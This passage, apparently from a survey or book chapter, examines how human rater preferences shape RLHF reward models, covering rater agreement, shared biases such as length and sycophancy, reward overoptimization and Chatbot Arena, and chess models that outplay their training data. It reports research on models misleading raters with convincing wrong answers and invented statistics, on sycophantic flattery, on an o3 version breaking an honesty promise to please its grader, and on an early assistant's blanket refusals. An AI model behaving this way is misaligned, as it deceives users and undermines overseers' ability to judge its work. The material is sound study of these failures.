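Ranking several answers at once saved time. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts gave about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. The comparisons within a ranking are far from independent, because one person made them all at one sitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together in one training step. AlphaGo's first evaluator had overfitted in a similar way when it trained on many positions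 from the same game.

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, raters preferred the larger InstructGPT 71% of the time, so part of the original gap arose because GPT-3 often didn't respond to a request by carrying it out.

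Bai and colleagues gave their raters far more freedom. Raters chatted with the assistant about anything, saw two possible replies at each turn, and continued from the one they chose. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Raters mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

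Early in the project, about 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced some 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues read these workers' conversations and kept the workers who wrote well and varied their topics, guessing that they would also be good judges. They did not screen anyone by the accuracy of their choices. They later compared about 320 of the workers' choices with their own, and only 63% matched. They suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, but careless rating or different tastes could also explain the low agreement.

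Bai and colleagues also found gold questions a poor fit. Every conversation was different, the assistant changed often, and raters who discussed harder subjects had lower agreement because the replies were harder to tell apart. Selecting raters by agreement would have favoured people who asked easy questions. Raters also reviewed each other's conversations, but the resulting scores didn't match the researchers' own impressions of quality.

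Even with these labels, raters preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that many of the writers' prompts were easy and unrealistic. The assistant improved partly because raters kept judging newer versions of it, about once a week in the final phase. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, comparisons from a mix of early and later versions produced a better assistant than comparisons from the earliest version alone. This fits the finding from Pong that raters need to keep comparing new behaviour as training proceeds.

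The question put to raters caused more trouble than the choice of raters. In the provocation task, raters picked the worse reply at each turn, so conversations deteriorated and the reward model's training data contained few examples of handling a harmful request well. Flat refusal was an easy way to get a high reward. An earlier version of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by training on more requests for help, and advised others to have raters choose the better reply.

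### Do the preferences carry over to new raters?

A model could simply learn the tastes of the few dozen people who trained it. To test for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and used none of their judgements for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened raters, so screening doesn't seem to have been necessary for consistent judgements.

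The second test split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. A reward model predicted the choices of raters in its training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so including a rater's group in training added only about three percentage points of accuracy. Two raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted the choices of a rater outside its training groups nearly as well as another rater would have.

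This is good evidence that preferences carried over to similar people doing the same job, but it is weak evidence about anyone else, because all the raters came from the same suppliers and worked for the same company, and most spoke English. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as fitting the preferences of a particular group, including the researchers who wrote the instructions, rather than human values in general.

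The other two projects offer weaker evidence. Stiennon and colleagues showed that raters' choices largely matched the researchers', but they had trained the raters to agree with them. Bai and colleagues split their data in half to test one reward model against another, but they split it by comparison, so the same raters could appear in both halves.

### One rater per comparison

Snow and colleagues had bought ten judgements of every item, but the RLHF projects usually bought one. Ouyang and colleagues did this to save money, while Stiennon and colleagues wanted to collect more comparisons. In Anthropic's chats, the user was the only person judging the replies.

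Combining several raters' judgements would have made each label more accurate. On comparisons that several people had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single rater agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three raters did so 77% of the time. Independent errors would produce similar figures. If raters and researchers are each right 83% of the time and err independently, one rater will match a researcher 72% of the time and a majority of three will do so 78% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from independent errors, which averaging can remove. The calculation leaves out mistakes that raters and researchers shared, and there were probably some, because the raters had learned from the researchers.

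Collecting three labels per comparison would also have reduced the number of comparisons to a third for the same effort. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so cutting the data to a third would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. It is unclear whether more accurate labels would have made up for that loss.

The reward model does some of the averaging itself, because it has to give similar rewards to similar answers. Imagine 100 prompts, each with a direct answer and a rambling one, and a different rater for each prompt. If 82 raters choose the direct answer, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives direct answers 1.5 points more than rambling ones. At that gap, each of the 82 choices pushes it wider with a force of 0.18 and each of the other 18 pushes it narrower with a force of 0.82, so the two sides balance. The result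 is the same as if all 100 raters had voted on one typical pair.

Anthropic's data suggest that some of the raters' individual mistakes cancelled out in practice. The largest reward model was trained only on the raters' judgements, but its choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the raters' own choices did.

Unlike the methods of Dawid and Skene or Crowd-BT, this averaging ignores who made each judgement. If half the raters guess at random and the others prefer direct answers 90% of the time, direct answers win 70% of comparisons overall. The gap in rewards shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.8, but direct answers still get the higher reward. Estimating each rater's reliability could identify the guessers and restore the gap.

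A consistent habit among raters is worse. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons come from raters who always choose an answer with a bulleted list, and everyone else is indifferent to lists. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with the list will win 60% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score it 0.4 points higher. Reinforcement learning will then add lists wherever possible, although most raters are indifferent to them. The risk is greater when a few people supply most of the data, as at Anthropic.

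Weighting raters would not have been easy, though, because the usual methods need several people to judge the same items. A reward model could stand in for the missing raters, as Raykar and colleagues' classifier did for radiologists, and each rater could be judged by how often they agreed with it. But raters with harder conversations or unusual tastes would then look unreliable. There was also little to gain from weighting raters in the summary project, since they had already passed training and checks. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with lower agreement didn't help, and that it was better to keep even the judgements raters had marked as uncertain.

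Single labels also don't show how much people disagree about a particular answer. If one rater chooses A over B, the next 99 might all agree or might split evenly, and the reward model can only estimate which from similar pairs. Ouyang and colleagues suggest collecting several judgements for some comparisons to find the cases where raters disagree and no single model can satisfy them all.

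## Errors that raters share, 2022 to 2026

A reward model can learn to favour long answers, just as it learns to favour bulleted lists in the earlier example. If two answers are equally good but 55% of raters choose the longer one, perhaps because it looks more thorough, the reward model scores it log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than it should.

Asking more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. After 100 comparisons of this kind, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the bias might not show up. After 10,000, the margin is 0.04, and the reward model will almost certainly favour longer answers.

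### How training enlarges a small bias

With a reward gap of 0.2, 55% of raters choose the longer answer and 45% the shorter, but reinforcement learning keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely, limited only by the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the total reward is at its maximum, the logarithm of the change in odds equals the reward gap divided by β, the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, as in Stiennon and colleagues' larger summary model, that logarithm is 0.2/0.05, or 4, so the odds of a long answer rise about 55-fold. A model that started out writing long and short answers equally often would end up writing long ones 98% of the time. If training stops earlier, the effect is smaller but goes in the same direction.

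Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored the resulting answers with the large one, treating its scores as the truth.

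They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In both cases the true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's scores gave too rosy a picture. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, the best of about 24 million, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the bd in the brackets becomes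 b log d.

Simple random noise in the rewards cannot explain the fall in the true score. Suppose each reward is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Answers with a reward 2 points higher are then 1 point better on average, so the noise halves the gain but does not reverse it. For the true score to fall, the noise must have a different shape or the reward model must make systematic mistakes that optimisation can exploit.

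Larger reward models and more comparisons both made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

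Gao and colleagues measured only the errors that arise when one model is trained to imitate another, so their experiment leaves out the raters' own biases. If the InstructGPT raters had favoured long answers, the large reward model would have learned to favour them too, and the extra length would have counted as true quality.

Training directly on comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training changed the results but did not stop the decline in quality, and may have worsened it. Smaller models were especially prone to exaggerating simple features such as length.

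### Confident answers and agreeable ones

Some biases that raters share are harder to measure than a preference for length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what raters overlook. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of raters marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to do the task lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

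In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their findings with those of the raters. The raters missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the cautious texts contained fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

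In the first experiment, raters agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a scale similar to kappa), so their level of agreement did not reveal the problem.

Assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though some may have deserved their higher scores. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models whose texts got the same scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF encourages assertiveness, but the evidence is weak because Llama 2 differed from the other models in many other ways.

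Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as praising a poem because the user wrote it or dropping a correct answer because the user doubts it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five chat assistants they tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

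To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues re-examined the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71% accuracy, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful replies. No feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but in the length example a similarly small preference, a 55–45 split, was enough for training to produce a strong habit.

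Sharma and colleagues also tested people directly, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five raters, who couldn't look anything up, chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a reply that convincingly agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The researchers suggest combining more people's preferences as one remedy. By Condorcet's argument, this would help with misconceptions that most raters recognize, but make the results worse for those that fool most of them.

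The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human preferences, scored a reply that agreed with a user's misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. The test was tough because Sharma and colleagues had used another reward model to pick each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts.

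Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy decreased. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored made its choices less sycophantic. The reward model had apparently learned something about truthfulness that it didn't apply by default.

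In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. The further training included imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so raters' choices may not be the only cause.

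It is less clear how much sycophancy bothers users. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found that researchers don't evaluate how people perceive the answers they class as sycophantic.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

The agreeable replies in Sharma and colleagues' test were designed to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary RLHF would produce misleading answers without anyone intending it. They used two tasks whose answers they could check. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

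The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other from raters' judgements of answers and arguments like those in the experiment. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Raters in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests, each running the program on an example and checking the result. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available.

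The raters who then judged the answers were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten to judge a program, and were paid more for correct judgements. The table shows how their judgements changed after the model's training.

| | Reading, public votes | Reading, task-specific judgements | Programming |
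|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters approved | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points | up 14.3 points |
| Raters' overall error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

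Before training, the model's wrong answers often contained clear signs of error. It might start an argument by defending one option and finish by defending the other, or write a program that failed the first test a rater tried. Training made its arguments more consistent and its invented evidence, which sometimes included made-up statistics, more believable. Training also made its programs harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its raters wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but raters immediately saw that it was wrong.

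The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. The raters hadn't become lazier either, since they spent about as long on the new answers as on the old ones. When Wen and colleagues ran the same kind of training with true correctness as the reward, accuracy went up and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

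Adding raters can reduce errors before training but increase them afterwards. In the first reading test, a rater approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it. If raters judged independently and all the wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of five would have approved 44% of them before training, slightly fewer than one rater, and 84% after it.

The experiment tested small models, with 7 billion parameters, on only two tasks, and the programming reward imitated human judgement rather than using it directly. It is still strong evidence that approval can rise without progress, because Wen and colleagues compared the same raters' judgements with known answers.

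A capable model might also adjust to a grader deliberately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, one on a set in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other on a set in which these preferences were swapped. Each copy then got a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

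A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The graders were automated, so the study doesn't show that models treat human raters the same way. If they do, a model could exploit a bias that it had read about but never encountered in training.

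### Giving raters more to go on

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that giving raters more time may not be enough. Their task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and the language model trained on it still became better at misleading people. The reading task's correct answers also came from people without a time limit, in groups of three to five, and training on those answers worked. This may be because these people had to answer the question themselves, while the others judged an argument for an answer, which gives a model more room to persuade.

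Expertise helps, but its effect is hard to separate from that of effort. Hosking and colleagues found errors that their raters had missed, but the researchers were also looking carefully for each kind of error. Wen and colleagues' raters had relevant experience and still approved many wrong answers. A specialist who already knows the answer would presumably do better, but neither study tested this.

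Raters can also check facts separately, so that a false claim doesn't get lost in an overall impression, but a checklist is not enough by itself. Hosking and colleagues slipped in texts written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although neither depends on the request. They seem to have decided that a text was bad and then marked it down on other criteria too. To correct that, raters need sources and time to use them, which the raters in Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions didn't have.

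Another approach is to show raters a critique written by an AI model. Checking a claim that line 12 of a program fails on an empty list is much easier than finding that flaw unprompted. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including deliberately misleading ones written by people. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that AI critics caught more bugs in programs than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic alone.

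These results are promising, but Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance for raters, with the exception of Saunders and colleagues' work, hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that misses the same errors as the model it checks could also reassure raters when it finds nothing wrong. Another automatic check, a detector that examines a model's internal activity, has already failed on unintended errors. It almost perfectly recognised the bad code of a deliberately sabotaged model but was hardly better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' trained model.

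### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

People who use a chatbot every day usually judge its answers without any of this help. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new reward had probably made the model more sycophantic. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but together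 they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't estimate how much each change had contributed.

Thumbs-up data has a weakness that Sharma and colleagues' test avoided. ChatGPT users who are told they are right are judging their own beliefs, whereas the raters in the test judged replies to somebody else's misconception. Users also click soon after the answer, before they find out whether the advice was good. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so careless clicks would largely have cancelled out, but the users' shared liking for agreement would not.

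OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but this test relied on the same sort of approval as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with that approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' verdict, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy, give its expert testers more say and block future launches over problems of this kind, even when user tests look good.

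### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, invites the public to judge many companies' models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site publishes a ranking based on a Bradley–Terry strength fitted to each model, because a simple share of wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. On a chess-style scale, a model whose answers win 55% of votes just because they are longer gets about 35 extra points.

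The site's researchers introduced a correction for this in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the model. For length alone, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γz)))

where s_A and s_B are the models' strengths and z is the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, z is only 0.02, but for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33. The fit estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the strengths. If voters favour length, γ absorbs the advantage, and a model no longer gains points simply by writing more. The models' answers have to vary in length from one prompt to another, or the fit couldn't easily tell a wordy model from a good one.

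Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang also corrected for the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, but length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction may go too far, because some answers are longer for good reasons. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a maths problem both longer and more likely to be right. They acknowledge this and say that settling it would require randomised experiments.

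The site has since found more biases. Chen, Chiang and colleagues proposed a similar correction for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began correcting for two biases in votes that came up during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. All these corrections rely on something a computer can record, whereas correcting for confident false claims would mean finding out which claims are false.

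### Picking the winner before the vote

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had submitted its own models to the site.

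Part of the advantage is luck. If a company submitted 27 identical copies of a model and each got 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance alone would make their scores vary by about 6 points, and the best score would be roughly 13 points too high. The company that runs the site, now called Arena, replied with a similar estimate: about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. It added that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after the release. It dismissed a larger figure of over 100 points, saying it came from a simulation with arbitrary settings.

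New votes correct for luck, but real versions of a model differ. A company that picks the version voters like best is doing best-of-n sampling with the public as the reward model. If voters prefer flattery or long answers, that version is likely to have more of whichever they prefer, and new voters with the same tastes will confirm its score. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators said that helping models optimise for millions of people's preferences was "a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on how often voters prefer the better answer, which can't be measured from votes alone.

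Singh and colleagues also objected that some companies got far more Arena data than others, and estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that the model would have won more human votes.

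Some of the dispute was about definitions. Arena said the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covered only fully open-source models, and it listed another 29.7% as models with public weights, making 38.6% in total. Arena also denied that its policy was secret, pointing out that it had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024. However, it promised to say explicitly that companies could test several versions, so the old rules had apparently not made that clear.

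The practice continues in late 2026. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which let companies test several unreleased versions and receive the results and conversations privately. If a company tested a model before release, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score and limiting companies to, for example, three versions at a time.

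Arena has also become a large business that sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it worked with and announced a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). Arena has since reported annualised business of $100 million, more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

It no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out longer tasks. The ranking is based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. An index it added in October tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished. One measure, of how reliably agents run commands on a computer, now uses an AI judge to decide whether a command failed.

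## Chess and Go models trained on players of every strength, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can use a chess engine to judge how good a player's move was, but they can't tell from Arena's votes how often voters pick the better answer. Today's engines play far better than any person and can estimate how much each move changes a player's chance of winning. Online servers have also saved hundreds of millions of games, along with the players' ratings. Researchers can therefore train a model on the games of many weak players and measure whether their mistakes cancel out.

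### Outplaying the players they copied

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on games from Lichess, a free chess server. They used only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the network. On this scale, a player rated 1500 should score roughly 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

The networks worked like small language models. They took a game as input in the form of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted what came next. They were not given the rules or a board. In test games, a network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Zhang and colleagues rated each network on 300 games against the engine Stockfish, set to three levels.

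The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when they almost always played the move they gave the highest probability. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how often they do this. The usual method raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 60%, 38% and 2%, and a temperature of 0.001 makes the first move almost certain. At a temperature of 1, a network plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. The same networks did not surpass their players at that setting, so the improvement came from how they chose among the moves.

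### Why the most common move can beat every player

Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Good moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | blunder | good | good | 67% |
| Player B | good | blunder | good | 67% |
| Player C | good | good | blunder | 67% |
| Copying the mixture | good 2 times in 3 | good 2 times in 3 | good 2 times in 3 | 67% |
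| Most common move | good | good | good | 100% |

A model that copies the mixture of players in effect picks one of them at random for every move, so its score is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of players who contribute equally to every position. If the players score R_1 to R_k, a perfect copy scores (R_1 + … + R_k)/k, which can't be higher than the best player's score. A model that always plays the most common move instead takes a vote in each position, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, so if two of three players see a danger, they outvote the one who doesn't.

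Now suppose that all three players fall for the same tempting move in position 1 and play well in the other two. Each player still gets 67% of the positions right, and voting gives the same result. If only two of them fall for it and the third never makes a mistake, voting gets 67% of the positions right, which is worse than the 78% from copying the mixture of players. The best player gets 100%.

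A good move can win the vote without a majority if the bad moves are scattered. If two players each find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise play a favourite blunder, different for each player, their combined moves are 40% good moves and 30% each blunder. The vote therefore always picks the good move, even though each player misses it more often than not.

Voting can improve on a single player who usually finds the best move but sometimes makes random mistakes, because the mistakes are less common than the best move. The chess experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from players correcting each other and how much came from removing each player's own inconsistency.

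Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to find out where the gain came from. In 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits weak players' tendency to play reasonably until they lose through one serious blunder.

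### Why the third network failed

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. To support this, they measured how much players' moves varied in about 3,000 positions that each came up more than 100 times. Moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500.

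The measurement is weak support, because players who more often find the same good move will also vary less. It can't distinguish agreement on good moves from shared mistakes, and it leaves out most of the middle game, where almost every position is unique. The networks may also have reached a limit, since the other two stopped at about 1500 as well and all three had to keep track of the board from text alone.

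Some of the same researchers later tested the theory on simulated experts, whose mistakes they could control. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented facts about fictional people and places, then generated paragraphs about them as if written by the experts. In one test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. A language model trained on these paragraphs answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

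Because the simulation made the mistakes independent, it confirms the argument but doesn't show how people err. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case voting may not help. They describe another way to beat the best expert, which works when people contribute more on the subjects they know. For two experts, a and b, a copy of the mixture can beat both only if

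average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0

where r is how well an expert does on an item and g is that expert's share of the training data on it.

Suppose one player gets 90% of moves right in the opening and 50% in the endgame, and another does the reverse. If the two phases are equally common, each player is right 70% of the time. If each supplies half the moves in each phase, a model that copies the mixture of their moves is also right 70% of the time. If each supplies 80% of the moves in their better phase, the model is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, without any voting. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes equal contributions.

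In Abreu and colleagues' simulation, this method gave nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Chess players have less freedom to specialise. They can steer towards openings they know, but they have to move in whatever position they reach.

### Keeping players apart by rating

Other researchers wanted to predict players' mistakes rather than remove them. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The networks predicted up to 53% of players' moves correctly, and each did best in or near its own band.

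Weakening a strong engine did not reproduce human players' mistakes. Versions of Stockfish that looked only a few moves ahead matched 33% to 41% of players' moves, and even the weakest version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves.

Maia networks were usually most accurate at predicting players rated one band above those they were trained on. For example, the 1100 network was most accurate on players rated 1200 to 1299. The voting effect may explain this, since a group's most common move may be better than the move a typical member plays. But good moves are also easier to predict in general, which would also shift peak accuracy toward stronger players.

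Maia's predictions also give a rough idea of how many blunders voting could not remove. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. In those cases the blunder was the most probable move for players of that strength, so a vote among them would repeat it. In one position, the networks predict that players choose a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500, so adding more players below that level to the vote would not help.

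Pooling everyone's games also loses track of who played what. Suppose 60% of weaker players choose move X and 10% choose the better move Y, while 5% of stronger players choose X and 70% choose Y. If three quarters of the games come from weaker players, the pooled shares are 46% for X and 25% for Y, so X wins the vote. A model that receives each player's rating as an extra input, like Maddison and colleagues' Go network of 2014, can play Y when set to a high rating and still predict that a weaker player will choose X.

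Chess ratings do a similar job to the reliability weights of the task platforms, but have the big advantage of being based on game results. A strong player who disagrees with everyone keeps a high rating by winning. The Dawid–Skene method weights workers by how often they agree with each other, so it can give a skilled minority too little weight.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, replaced the nine Maia networks with a single network, Maia-3, that takes both players' ratings as input. It learns one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and blends them for ratings in between. For a rating of 1500, the blend is 70% of the first list and 30% of the second. This lets the network apply what it learns at one level to neighbouring ones. Most Lichess games come from mid-level players, so Monroe and colleagues resampled the games to give every level equal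 weight.

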